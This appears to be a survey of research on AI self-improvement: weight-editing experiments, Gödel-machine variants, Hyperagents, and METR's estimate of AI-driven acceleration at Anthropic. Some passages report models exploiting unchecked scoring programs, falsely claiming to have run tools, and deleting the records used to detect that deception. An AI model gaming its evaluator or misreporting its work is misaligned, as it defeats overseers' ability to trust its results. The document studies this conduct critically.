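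### How the edit works

One of the model's edits used this formula:

new W = W − αuuᵀW

W is a matrix through which a layer writes its output, u is a direction in the hidden states, and α is the fraction of the output along u that the edit removes. For example, if W produces the output (10, 4), with u = (1, 0) and α = 0.05, the edit removes 5% of the 10 along u, and the output becomes (9.5, 4). Anything at right angles to u stays the same.

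The model chose u by comparing its hidden states in 20 answers that finished and 20 that ran out of tokens. It first tried weakening this difference in late layers, but this made the answers worse in most tests. It then moved to layer 8 of 64, where removing 5% of the difference helped in all three of its paired tests.

On the practice problems used in those tests, accuracy rose from 22.4% to 29.6%. But on 490 new problems, with eight answers per problem, it rose only from 57.2% to 58.3%. The practice tests used a much lower token limit, which explains some of this difference. The model had also used the practice problems to find the edit, so the smaller gain is the better estimate of the edit's effect.

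### Where the 6.6-point gain came from

A second set of eight sessions produced larger gains. In these sessions, the surrounding program tested the model's chosen edit on reserved practice problems before the model decided whether to submit it.

| Session | Edit | Change on the 490 new problems |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Faster forgetting in 7 layers | +0.5 points (not significant) |
| 2 | Reverses and strengthens one direction in the last layer | +4.0 points |
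| 3, 4 and 7 | None kept | |
| 5 and 6 | Withdrawn after the check | |
| 8 | Slightly faster forgetting in 48 layers | +6.6 points |

In session 8, the model made a very simple edit, adding 0.5 to a setting that controls how quickly its 48 Gated DeltaNet layers forget stored information. Accuracy rose from 57.2% to 63.8%, a gain that is unlikely to be due to chance (95% confidence interval 5.0 to 8.1 points).

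Most of this improvement seems to come from the model finishing more answers. The program marks an answer wrong if the model is still thinking after 16,384 tokens. This happened to 33.6% of the original model's answers and 26.1% of the edited model's. Among finished answers, accuracy was about 86% both before and after the edit. The edit from session 2 shows the same pattern.

This is still an improvement. In one case, the original model repeated a sentence 549 times and never answered, while the edited model solved the problem. The extra answers that finished may also have been for harder problems, so it is useful that 86% of them were correct. But these results do not show that the edited model reasons better when it does reach an answer. A higher token limit might recover some of the same answers, but it would use more computation each time, while the edit adds no computation per token.

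The check on reserved problems also predicted the size of the gains poorly. The edits from sessions 1 and 8 both gained 2.5 points in that check, but 0.5 and 6.6 points on the new problems. A stricter check might have rejected the best edit.

### Improvements that do not yet stack

Each of the eight sessions started from the original weights, and each submitted edit replaced the previous one, so session 8 did not build on the 4.0 points gained in session 2. Fan and colleagues describe the model as only getting more accurate over the sessions. This is true of the version in use, but it can give the wrong impression that the gains accumulated.

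The steady rise also depended on the order of the sessions. If session 8 had come before session 2, session 2's edit would have replaced session 8's better one, and accuracy would have fallen from 63.8% to 61.3%. The results are therefore closer to eight separate attempts at the same task than to eight rounds of improvement. In five of the eight sessions, the model withdrew or had nothing to submit. Two sessions under an earlier version of the procedure also ended without a submitted edit.

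Withdrawing a bad edit is useful, but recursive self-improvement would also require an edited model to run the next session and find further improvements more easily than the original did. Fan and colleagues propose using the edited model this way in future work. An edit that mainly helps the model finish its answers might help in such a session, since the model also has to reason about its own weights within a token limit. But the gain would probably shrink as fewer answers were left unfinished.

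### Repairing a damaged copy

Fan and colleagues also tested whether the model could find a fault they had planted. They replaced eight rows of one matrix in a copy of the model with random noise, after which the copy solved none of the 200 test problems. They then asked the undamaged model to repair the copy, telling it only that some values were corrupt.

The model calculated the ratio of the largest weight to the median weight size in each of many matrices. The ratio was 1,397 in the damaged matrix and no more than 162 in any other. The model therefore limited extreme weights in that matrix and 19 others to 15 times the median. This raised the copy's accuracy from 0% to 33.0%, compared with 58.5% for the undamaged model. On six sets of image tasks that the model had not used to find the repair, accuracy rose from 7.3% to 70.2%, compared with 84.3% for the undamaged model.

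The diagnosis was correct, but the repair changed too much. When Fan and colleagues limited the extreme weights only in the damaged matrix, accuracy reached 55.0%. The fault was also unusually easy to spot because they had used noise 200 times as large as the matrix's normal variation, after weaker noise hardly affected accuracy. Real faults in a model's reasoning are unlikely to be this obvious.

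### Does the ability appear only in larger models?

Smaller models from the same family failed at both tasks. The model with 2 billion weights made no edits, and about 90% of the code it wrote to examine its own weights failed. The 4-billion-weight model kept adding edits that reduced its accuracy to 0%, but withdrew them at the end. The 9-billion-weight model submitted an edit that lowered its accuracy from 47.5% to 0%. The 4- and 9-billion-weight models mostly tried guesses, such as adding random noise, while the largest model measured its hidden states first and responded to its test results.

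This supports Fan and colleagues' claim that the ability grows with model size, but each smaller model had only one complete session per task. The self-improvement comparison was also uneven, because the largest model succeeded only in sessions with a lower token limit than the others had, which made tests faster and allowed more of them. With the same limit, it withdrew its edit too. The repair task gives a fairer comparison, since all four models had the same limits. Only the largest succeeded at it.

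One model can also edit another. Fan and colleagues cite a blog post, also from November 2026, in which Rikiya Takehi and colleagues had a frontier model edit a much smaller one. The frontier model traced the smaller model's repetitive answers to one direction in its hidden states and removed that direction from two layers.

### Changing weights and scaffold together

None of these systems rewrites the scaffold that surrounds its language model. *Harness-Aware Self-Evolving* (Luo, Huang and colleagues, 2026) combines both kinds of change in a system called HASE. A single model, Qwen3-8B, can either submit a solution to a task or edit parts of its scaffold, such as the prompt, the memory or the code that retrieves examples. On some tasks, it can also edit the program that scores its solutions.

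The GRPO algorithm trains the model's weights to favour sequences of actions that end in good solutions. At first, an edit to the scaffold applies only to the attempt that produced it. After each phase of training, a fixed program tests the most promising edits and keeps the best for the next phase.

Letting a model edit its own scoring program is risky. In one geometry problem, a model had to place 11 points inside a triangle so that the smallest triangle formed by any three of them was as large as possible. Luo and colleagues deliberately left the check that the points were inside out of the scoring program. The model placed points far outside the triangle and scored 0.0271, but a separate evaluator that it could not edit gave the solution zero. The system used this disagreement as a test case, and the model added the missing check.

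With the scoring program repaired but the model's weights frozen, the best valid score levelled off at 0.0219. It reached 0.0361 when the weights were trained further. This is good evidence that changing both can work better than changing only the scaffold, but it doesn't show that the two changes made each other more effective, because a model trained with a correct scoring program from the start might have done just as well.

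In a similar task, packing circles into a square, the scoring program needed two repairs. The model first exploited missing checks for circles that overlapped or crossed the boundary. After these checks were added, it exploited a tolerance for overlaps that was 10,000 times too large. The outside evaluator exposed this as well, and after the second repair the model matched AlphaEvolve's best result. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that a repaired scoring program is known to be right only on the cases tested so far.

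HASE also did well at matching descriptions of symptoms to 22 diseases. Qwen3-8B scored 59.4% when given five examples and 87.0% with the scaffold that HASE produced. A model with 120 billion weights scored 86.8% with a scaffold designed by Claude Code.

Unlike Fan and colleagues' sessions, each phase of HASE starts with the weights and scaffold left by the previous one, so changes can accumulate. But they accumulate separately for each task, and people decide which files the model may edit. The rising scores show that the model found better solutions, not that it became better at finding improvements.

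## What happens when an AI agent rewrites its own program?

An AI agent that rewrites its own program can become much better at the tasks used to test it, and sometimes at making further changes. Nobody has yet shown that these gains keep building on one another. Most of these agents change only the code and prompts around a model and leave the model's weights fixed.

In the strictest version of this idea, a program may make a change only after proving that the change will help.

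### The Gödel machine: no change without a proof

Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, described a program that starts with two parts. One is an ordinary problem solver, such as a reinforcement-learning algorithm. The other is a proof searcher, which reasons from axioms, or statements that it takes as true. The axioms describe:

- how each instruction changes the state of the computer
- the program's own initial code, including the proof searcher
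- what the designers know about the environment
- the rewards for good results and the costs of computation, including the search for proofs

The machine tries to maximize its utility, which is the total reward it can expect from the present until the end of its life at time T:

utility = E[r(now) + r(now + 1) + … + r(T)]

The searcher looks for a new program and a proof that switching to it now gives higher utility than leaving the code alone. Once it finds both, it switches. The new program may replace any part of the existing code, including the searcher.

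For example, suppose a machine has 1,000 steps left and earns 1 point per step, for a total of 1,000 points. Installing a rewrite would take 100 steps, during which the machine would earn nothing, but afterward it would earn 1.2 points per step. Its total would then be 900 × 1.2 = 1,080 points, so the rewrite looks worthwhile.

But suppose this rewrite gains its speed by deleting the proof searcher, which would have found a better rewrite 100 steps later. The better one also takes 100 steps to install but earns 1.5 points per step. Waiting for it would earn 100 + 800 × 1.5 = 1,300 points. Switching now is therefore not better than leaving the code alone, so a machine with correct axioms cannot prove that it is.

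In Schmidhuber's optimality theorem, the value of leaving the code alone includes everything the searcher might find later, so a proved rewrite must be better than waiting. The machine therefore cannot get stuck by accepting a small gain that blocks a larger one. This guarantee holds only relative to the axioms and the chosen utility. If the axioms describe the environment wrongly, a valid proof can still lead to a bad change.

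### Why useful proofs are out of reach

Gödel showed in 1931 that any consistent formal system able to express basic arithmetic contains true statements it cannot prove. A Gödel machine must therefore ignore some changes that would help. A real machine also has limited time and memory, so it misses improvements whose proofs are too long to find.

An even bigger problem for modern AI is that nobody can write down suitable axioms. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of adding a testing tool to a coding agent. The tool's effect depends on the task and on how the language model was trained, so even a tool that seems obviously useful might confuse the model in some settings. A proof that the tool helps would need to cover the behaviour of billions of weights on software problems described in ordinary English. Better theorem provers alone would not solve this,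 because a proof also needs precise premises.

Engineers constantly adopt changes that work well in tests but that nobody has proved useful. This makes it unconvincing to argue, as Schmidhuber did, that these limits should not worry us because people cannot do much either if no proof exists. His own success-story algorithm of the 1990s, which Ren and colleagues describe, also judged changes by their results. It undid a program's changes to itself if they did not lead to faster long-term gains in reward.

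### The Darwin Gödel Machine: tests instead of proofs

The Darwin Gödel Machine applies this kind of trial and error to coding agents. It begins with one simple agent that can run commands and edit files, and it keeps an archive of that agent's descendants. Each iteration has five steps:

- The surrounding program picks a parent from the archive.
- A separate language model, OpenAI's o1, reads the record of a task that the parent failed. It proposes one general improvement, written like a request to a software engineer.
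- The parent, running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, carries out the request on its own code to produce a child.
- The program tests the child on 10 tasks, then on 50 more if the child can still edit code. On one of the two benchmarks, a child that solves over 40% of these and ranks in the archive's top two gets another 140 tasks.
- Every child that can still edit code joins the archive, even if it scored lower than its parent.

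The staged tests save money by examining only promising agents closely. The archive lets the search return to an agent that looked unimpressive at first but turns out to be a good starting point. The chance of picking an agent as a parent is proportional to this weight:

weight = 1 / (1 + exp(−10 × (score − 0.5))) × 1 / (1 + number of working children)

The left-hand factor favours high scores, and the right-hand one favours agents that have not yet had many children. With three agents in the archive, it might work like this:

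| Agent | Score | Working children | Weight | Chance of selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20% | 3 | 0.012 | 3% |
| Newer agent | 40% | 0 | 0.269 | 71% |
| Best agent | 50% | 4 | 0.100 | 26% |

The search most often picks the newer agent, although it does not have the highest score. The starting agent still has a small chance.

### What 80 iterations achieved

Zhang and colleagues ran the system for 80 iterations on each of two benchmarks. SWE-bench Verified consists of reported problems in open-source Python projects, and Polyglot consists of programming exercises in several languages. On SWE-bench, the starting agent solved 20.0% of the tasks and the best evolved agent solved 50.0%. On the full Polyglot benchmark, the score went from 14.2% to 30.7%. The agents in these tests ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o3-mini, which are old models by late 2026, so the results show how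 much a scaffold can add to a model but don't measure what current agents can do.

Many of the improvements were sensible engineering. The starting agent could change a file only by overwriting all of it, and one of its descendants added a command to replace a specific piece of text. Others added the ability to view selected lines, or to make several attempts at a task and have a language model choose the best one. The starting agent was deliberately simple, so some of the gain probably came from removing obvious handicaps.

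The Polyglot results also show how a noisy benchmark can exaggerate progress. On the 50 tasks that guided the search, the score rose from 14.0% to 38.0%, but the same final agent scored only 30.7% on the full benchmark. This gap is more likely due to selection than to easier tasks, since the starting agent scored about the same on both sets. If 20 agents can each solve 30% of all tasks, the best of them will typically score about 42% on a sample of 50 by chance alone. Agents may also adapt to the sampled tasks.

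Three runs on Polyglot averaged 40.7% with a standard deviation of 2.3 points, so the method does not depend on one lucky run. But repeating the search does not remove the bias that comes from picking the best agent using a small sample, because every run picks its agent that way.

### How much did self-editing add?

Zhang and colleagues removed parts of the system one at a time to find out which mattered. In one version, the original agent made every edit, so better agents never made changes themselves. Another always picked the highest-scoring parent, and a third kept only the latest working agent.

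| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot (50 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Only the latest agent kept | 23.0% | 14.0% |
| Original agent makes every edit | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| Best agent is always the parent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |

On SWE-bench, 19 of the 30 points gained were therefore possible without improving the agent that made the edits. Letting improved agents make further edits added the other 11 points and seems to have made the edits more reliable. In the full system, 51.3% of new agents could still edit code, compared with 32.5% when the original agent made every change.

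This is good evidence that self-editing helped, but a full run on SWE-bench took about two weeks and cost about $22,000, while each run without self-editing or without the archive cost about $10,000. All versions ran for the same number of iterations, so it is unclear how much more the cheaper versions would have improved with a $22,000 budget.

Another useful baseline would have been the starting agent with as many attempts per task as the evolved agents. If an agent has a 20% chance of solving a task, three independent attempts give it a 49% chance of solving it at least once. The real gain would be smaller, because an agent usually fails the same hard tasks repeatedly and must recognize which of its answers are correct. But some of the evolved agents do make several attempts, and the better agents generally cost more to run. None of the ablations included this baseline, so part of the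 improvement may come from extra computation that people could have added by hand.

### Do the new programs work elsewhere?

*Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* (2026) warns that repeatedly optimizing an agent against a fixed set of tasks may encourage it to learn the quirks of those tasks. If an agent has learned only these quirks, its advantage should disappear with a different model or different tasks. Zhang and colleagues tested the best agents from both benchmarks under new conditions.

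| Where the agent evolved | New test | Starting agent | Evolved agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench | SWE-bench with Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% |
| SWE-bench | SWE-bench with o3-mini | 23.0% | 33.0% |
| SWE-bench | Polyglot | 14.2% | 28.9% |
| Polyglot | SWE-bench | 20.0% | 24.5% |
| Polyglot | Polyglot with Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 32.0% | 33.3% |
| Polyglot | Polyglot with Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 35.6% | 36.8% |

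The agent that evolved on SWE-bench transferred well. It did almost as well on Polyglot as the agent that had evolved there, and it more than tripled the score of a newer model. The Polyglot agent's gains were much narrower. With other models, it improved on the starting agent by only about one point, which could easily be noise. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the improvements generalize across models, but the evidence is convincing only for the SWE-bench agent.

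People also kept the language models frozen and did not let the agents change the archive, the selection formula or the tests. Zhang and colleagues assumed that an agent that gets better at coding also gets better at modifying itself. This is reasonable when the agent's program is code, but an agent trained to write poetry would not get better at modifying itself as its poems improved.

### Picking parents by their descendants

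The Huxley-Gödel Machine, which Wenyi Wang and colleagues introduced in 2025, judges an agent by the success of its clade, meaning the agent and all its descendants. It does this because an agent that scores well may not produce descendants that do. For example, one agent might solve 45% of its tasks while its clade solves 30 out of 100, and another might solve 35% while its clade solves 45 out of 100. The Darwin Gödel Machine's score would favour the first agent, but the Huxley-Gödel Machine would favour the second.

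The clade's record is uncertain, especially when it is short. *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) explains that the Huxley-Gödel Machine handles this with Thompson sampling, which gives little-tested clades a chance without always favouring them. For each clade, it draws a random success rate from the range that fits the results so far, then expands the clade with the highest draw. A clade that has solved 3 of 6 tasks has a wide range, so its draw will sometimes be higher than that of a clade that has solved 45 of 100, and sometimes much lower.

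Wang and colleagues also proved that, under certain assumptions, knowing the true value of every clade would be enough to imitate a Gödel machine. This explains why measuring descendants is useful, but it does not guarantee that the actual system makes optimal changes. The true value depends on descendants that do not exist yet, so the system has to estimate it from those already tested.

Other successors try to make testing faster and less expensive. In *Self Improvement via Fast Tree-search*, Fu, Kulanthaivelu and Yamada (2026) identify testing new agents as the main bottleneck. In their system, SIFT, a language model compares pairs of code changes, and a statistical model turns the wins and losses into a strength score for each change. If one change scores 3 and another scores 1, the first is predicted to win 3 out of 4 comparisons between them. SIFT runs the expensive tests only on the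 most promising agents. It did better than earlier tree searches on the full Polyglot benchmark while using less time and money.

*SelfSearch* (2026) leaves out task rewards. Each agent gives its successor a record of how it modified itself, and the successor uses this record to guide the next change. This avoids tying the search to one benchmark, but people still need separate tests to find out whether the resulting agents are better.

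### Hyperagents: can a system learn how to improve?

Hyperagents, first released in March 2026, can also rewrite the procedure that proposes their changes. Zhang and colleagues first let them improve at two tasks at the same time, predicting whether conferences had accepted research papers and writing reward functions for training a four-legged robot. The best agents' median score on unseen papers rose from 0.0 to 0.710, compared with 0.630 for a system designed by people. On a new robot task, their median score rose from 0.060 to 0.372, slightly above the 0.348 of a standard reward function.

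The original Darwin Gödel Machine scored 0.0 on both, because people had designed its fixed instructions for coding. When Zhang and colleagues rewrote those instructions by hand for the new tasks, it scored 0.590 and 0.348. Hyperagents scored higher than this customized version, but the difference was not statistically significant. Their main advantage was that they reached this level without people customizing them.

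The more important experiment tested whether the improvement procedure itself had become better. Zhang and colleagues moved hyperagents from these two tasks to an unrelated one, grading solutions to Olympiad mathematics problems. They froze the procedure and let it spend 50 rounds modifying the part that did the grading. They also transferred each part separately.

| What they transferred | Median gain in grading accuracy | 95% confidence interval |
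|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.0 | 0.0 to 0.130 |
| Only the part that performs tasks | 0.100 | 0.0 to 0.560 |
| Only the improvement procedure | 0.620 | 0.550 to 0.660 |
| Both parts | 0.630 | 0.540 to 0.630 |
| Both parts of a customized Darwin Gödel Machine agent | 0.0 | 0.0 to 0.010 |

Nearly all of the benefit came from the improvement procedure, so the hyperagents had learned something general about making changes. Some had written code to track their scores over many generations, and others kept notes on what had worked. One hyperagent noted that generation 55 judged papers accurately but too harshly and that generation 64 was better balanced, and suggested combining the two. After a later change made the agent accept 94% of papers, it noted that this was an overcorrection.

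However, part of the improvement from 0.0 to 0.630 came from correcting the format of the answers. The starting agents scored zero at grading because they did not use the required format, not because the language model could not judge mathematics. The initial procedure was also only a one-line instruction, which left a lot of room for improvement. The experiment shows that a skill for improving agents can transfer, but it does not show that the skill can keep growing.

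### An agent that designs optimizers

*Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (Yu, Gong and colleagues, September 2026) applies the same idea to optimizers, using an agent called HADA. The agent designs optimizers for black-box problems, where an algorithm can measure how good a solution is but has no gradient to follow. It was not used to design optimizers that train neural networks, such as Adam. The starting optimizer evolves a population of solutions, while a small neural network adjusts two of the settings.

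HADA has two agents, both running on DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The task agent rewrites the optimizer's code, and the hyper agent rewrites the instructions and code of both agents. Neither may change the files that run the evaluation. The score measures how much of the possible improvement an optimizer achieves. For example, if the error starts at 100 and the best possible error is 0, an optimizer that reduces it to 5 scores 0.95.

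After 100 rounds, HADA's best optimizer averaged 0.9674 on 16 test functions, compared with 0.8942 for GLEET, the best existing method, and 0.8342 for CMA-ES, the weakest. Yu and colleagues call this a 121.7% improvement over GLEET because HADA's lead over CMA-ES is about 122% larger than GLEET's. It is more useful to compare their shortfalls from a perfect score, which were 0.106 for GLEET and 0.033 for HADA, or about 69% less.

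This is a large gain, but the search had evaluated candidates on the same test functions, so those functions were not a held-out test. Yu and colleagues also tried the finished optimizer, without retraining it, in four different settings, including planning routes for drones. They report that it did not overfit easily, which is better evidence that it is generally useful.

It is less clear that HADA's ability to rewrite itself was responsible. People wrote the hyper agent's initial instructions, which already included a warning that task agents tended to make only small adjustments, a direction to encourage completely different algorithms, and the names of several such algorithms. The ablations varied the language model, the starting optimizer and whether the optimizer's neural network could change, but none kept the hyper agent fixed. HADA outperformed LLaMEA, another system in which a language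 model designs optimizers, with the same token budget, but the two systems differ in too many ways to attribute that result to self-editing.

### When a better score does not mean a better agent

Self-modifying agents can also raise their scores without doing what people want. For example, Zhang and colleagues found that in the Darwin Gödel Machine, Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes wrote that it had run a tool and described the results, although it had not used the tool. They asked the system to evolve agents that avoided this, and scored each agent from 0 to 2.

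One agent scored 1.67 by making real progress on the problem. Another reached a perfect 2.0 after only two changes, but the false reports remained. The agent had removed the records that the scoring program used to detect them, despite an instruction not to change those records.

Zhang and colleagues had hidden the detection code from the agents, which made such gaming less common but did not stop it. Protecting the scoring program was not enough either, because the agent could still change the program's input.

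The researchers ran all their agents in isolated environments with time limits and restricted network access. They also recorded every change, so people could check how an agent had earned its score. Hyperagents warns that safeguards like these may become harder to maintain if agents begin to change faster than people can review them. Reading the code changes is still practical, and it can reveal problems that don't show up in the score.

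### Do the gains compound or flatten?

The Darwin Gödel Machine provides some evidence that gains can compound, since its improved agents made better edits than the original agent did. When only the original agent made edits, progress slowed early. But Zhang and colleagues say it is still unknown whether the full system would keep improving in a longer run.

In a more direct test, Zhang and colleagues ran hyperagents on mathematics grading for 200 rounds, this time letting the improvement procedure keep changing. Hyperagents with experience from the earlier tasks reached a median of 0.640, while those that started from scratch reached 0.610. Earlier experience gave them a useful head start, but the difference between these medians was not statistically significant, so there is no good evidence that it improved their final performance.

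The transferred hyperagents had also reached 0.630 after 50 rounds with a frozen procedure. Another experiment, which ran for 200 rounds with a procedure that could keep improving, ended at 0.640. If the ability to improve had been compounding, the difference would probably have been larger.

HADA improved in jumps. Its score in the search rose from 0.877 to 0.920 by round 4, then made no overall progress for almost 60 rounds. In round 63, the hyper agent instructed itself to check more carefully whether changes were really new, and instructed the task agent to combine different kinds of search. The next optimizer scored 0.971. A better way of searching may have led to this better result, but a single jump in a single run could also be luck.

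An agent may still be getting better at improving itself when its curve flattens, because scores on these tasks cannot go above 1 and the last few points are usually the hardest to gain. Researchers could test this more fairly by giving early and late versions of an agent the same starting program, the same budget and a new task with plenty of room for improvement. The Hyperagents transfer experiment comes close, but it compared only two stages, a very simple initial procedure and an evolved one. Comparing several later stages would be more informative.

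Zhang and colleagues suggest that future versions of the Darwin Gödel Machine might overcome the limits of a frozen model by rewriting the code that trains the model. They did not try this because training is expensive.

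## Is AI already speeding up its own development, and would that compound?

AI is already speeding up its own development, at least at one leading company. In November 2026, the evaluator METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its Claude models about twice as fast as it had before late 2025, and that AI was probably the main reason. Whether this speed-up will compound is much less certain.

At an AI company, people use one model to write code and run experiments, then train another model to succeed it. The first model stays the same, unlike the Darwin Gödel Machine, which rewrites its own code, or Qwen3.5-27B, which edited its own weights. A successor that is better at research helps the company build the next model sooner. In 1965, Good described a similar loop in which machines design better machines, but today people still direct the most important work.

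### AlphaEvolve's savings in Gemini's training

Google published an early measurement of such a loop in 2025. AlphaEvolve, the code-editing system that Li and colleagues used on game-playing algorithms, needs a person to supply instructions, a starting program and an evaluator that scores new versions. Language models then propose changes, and the system keeps the best correct programs as material for later proposals (*Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs*, 2026). The survey *Towards Scientific Intelligence* (2025) lists data-centre scheduling, circuit design and compiler code among Google's uses of the system.

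In May 2025, Google DeepMind reported that AlphaEvolve, running on Gemini models, had sped up a matrix-multiplication routine used in training Gemini by 23%. This cut Gemini's total training time by 1%.

Gemini's training time fell by only 1% because the routine AlphaEvolve sped up is a small part of training. Running 1.23 times as fast cuts the routine's time by about 19%, so for that to save 1% of the total, the routine must have taken up about 5% of training. Even making it infinitely fast would have shortened training by only about 5%. The feedback loop was also weak, because a Gemini model that takes 1% less time to train is no better at finding the next saving.

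### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, tried to measure AI's effect on a whole company. A team equivalent to about 2.5 full-time staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The team interviewed about 15 employees and examined data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment from Anthropic but accepted free use of its models. It did not ask to try the unreleased models itself, as Brinsa notes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026).

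The main published measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. METR compared how fast new models' scores rose before and after October 2025. It included unreleased models, which it dated by when most employees gained access to them.

| Analysis | Pace since October 2025, relative to before |
|---|---|
| Main analysis | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
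| Other reasonable choices of method | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

The 95% interval understates the uncertainty because, as Brinsa explains, it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Different assumptions about how task difficulty varies can move the estimate anywhere from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of them fit the data about equally well. A slow period at Anthropic before late 2025 could also exaggerate the later increase.

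METR offers two explanations for the lower figure across all developers. Anthropic's earlier figures may understate its models' abilities, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. If the earlier figures are too low, the true acceleration at Anthropic is less than 1.9.

Another possibility is that Anthropic made one large jump and then returned to its old pace. In April 2026 it introduced Mythos, a line of models larger than its previous ones. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, argues that a single jump could explain the public models' scores but not the internal models' scores. In *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), a LessWrong user redrew METR's graph with a jump at Mythos and found that progress afterwards was still 1.63 times as fast as before. The analysis is informal and uses few data points, but it suggests that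 a jump explains only part of the increase.

### How much of the acceleration is due to AI?

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It thinks factors other than AI played a large role in late 2025, and one employee told METR's staff that hiring had probably mattered most. By October 2026, METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the increase. If Anthropic's pace had doubled from 1 to 2, AI would have contributed 0.8 of the increase, and the pace without AI would be about 1.2.

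This estimate is harder to check than the 1.9. Anthropic had the right to redact private information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. Anthropic said these details were confidential and could help its competitors speed up their own work. METR acknowledged that readers have to rely on its judgement more than would be ideal. That judgement deserves some weight because METR's staff saw data that no other outsider has seen, but Anthropic's own researchers disagreed about how much of the speed-up came from AI.

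METR mostly describes AI helping people. It found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human involvement, although researchers described "signs of life".

### Anthropic's threshold

Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for AI that dramatically accelerates progress. According to Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, the threshold requires that Anthropic observe or expect progress at twice the fastest sustained pace from before AI contributed much to research, and that automation be a plausible cause. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment.

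The company's position changed several times during 2026:

- Anthropic's February risk report relied partly on a staff survey. METR (2026) concluded in May that the report did not adequately support its conclusion, and criticized the survey's small sample and its framing.
- In August, Anthropic wrote that AI had made its research significantly faster but not twice as fast, as Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reported. A private version gave a central estimate just below 2, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in it.
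- METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed in November that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold.
- On November 10, Anthropic announced in a securities filing that it had met the threshold.

Anthropic based its November statement on its overall rate of progress and on the models it expects to build, rather than on what it had observed from current models (Zinner, 2026, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*), so the statement is not a new measurement of a doubling. A day earlier, Anthropic had judged that Claude Mythos 5.2, its newest model, did not meet the threshold. The two statements are compatible because the policy counts expected progress as well as observed progress.

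### Why eight times as much code does not mean eight times the progress

In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's staff merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher giving a personal opinion, estimated what this implies about research:

research output = code^0.5 × other work^0.5

The exponents reflect an assumption that researchers used to spend half their time coding. With eight times as much code and the same amount of other work, output is 8^0.5, or 2.83, times as high. But research also needs computing power for experiments. Kwa's formula for the pace of research multiplies the speed-up in people's work, raised to the power 0.55, by the increase in compute, raised to the power 0.45. If compute stays the same, a 2.83-fold speed-up in people's work makes research 2.83^0.55 = 1.77 times as fast. Doubling the pace of research would require people's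 work to be about 3.5 times as fast.

Even 2.83 may be too high, because AI may write more lines than people do for the same result. In an earlier METR trial, developers who could use AI wrote very roughly 1.8 times as much code per task. Adjusting for that would leave about 4.4 times as much useful code and bring researchers' speed-up close to 2. Some of the extra code may also have little value. A commenter on Kwa's note wrote that AI lets their team test more product ideas, but that they find good ones about as often as before. But the calculation leaves out any help AI gives with reading, planning or writing. If AI made that work 1.3 times as productive, the estimate would rise from 2.83 to 3.22.

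Asking researchers gives much higher numbers. Anthropic's staff reported a median fourfold increase in output in March. In October, they reported an average increase of about twelvefold through emoji votes in Slack. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* questioned the March figure, asking how Anthropic had worded the question and how long staff had spent answering it. *My picture of the present in AI*, written before Anthropic announced Mythos, estimates that AI had made engineering work at OpenAI and Anthropic about 1.6 times as fast.

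Self-reports are hard to trust because developers in METR's 2025 trial believed that AI had made them about 20% faster when it had actually made them about 20% slower. The tools have improved greatly since then, but measuring their effect has become harder. When METR tried to repeat the experiment, many developers would not take part because they did not want to work without AI (METR, 2026). METR thinks that AI now speeds developers up more than in early 2025, but calls its data only very weak evidence of the size of the speedup.

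Cotra works in the opposite direction, from a doubling of overall progress to how much faster researchers must be working. Suppose better software and more training compute each contribute one unit of progress a year, for a total of two. To reach four while compute still contributes one, software must improve three times as fast. If people's work and experiment compute matter equally, people's work has to speed up by the square of three, or nine times. Cotra gives a range of four to nine times at first, and perhaps ten by now, because the easiest discoveries have already been made.

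Cotra's estimate of ten is higher than Kwa's 3.5 mainly because Cotra separates training compute from research. Cotra notes that ten is surprisingly close to the twelvefold self-reports, but the match is weak support because the estimate depends on several assumptions and the self-reports come from an informal poll. Both calculations imply that if AI has doubled the overall pace of progress, it must have sped up researchers' own work by much more than a factor of two.

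### Can AI choose good experiments?

If writing code comes to take almost no effort, choosing which experiments to run becomes more important. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested this ability separately from coding. The model or human expert being tested described experiments, and the same coding agent, Claude Opus 4.8, always carried them out. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours on one high-end GPU. The eight tasks included choosing training data and fine-tuning language models.

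The main measure is a compute multiplier. If an expert needs 40 GPU-hours to reach a score and a model needs 20, the model's multiplier is 2. Claude Opus 5.5 had a multiplier of 2.3 (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37), measured against the best attempt on each task among 24 experts. An average run cost $282, compared with $9,123 for an expert.

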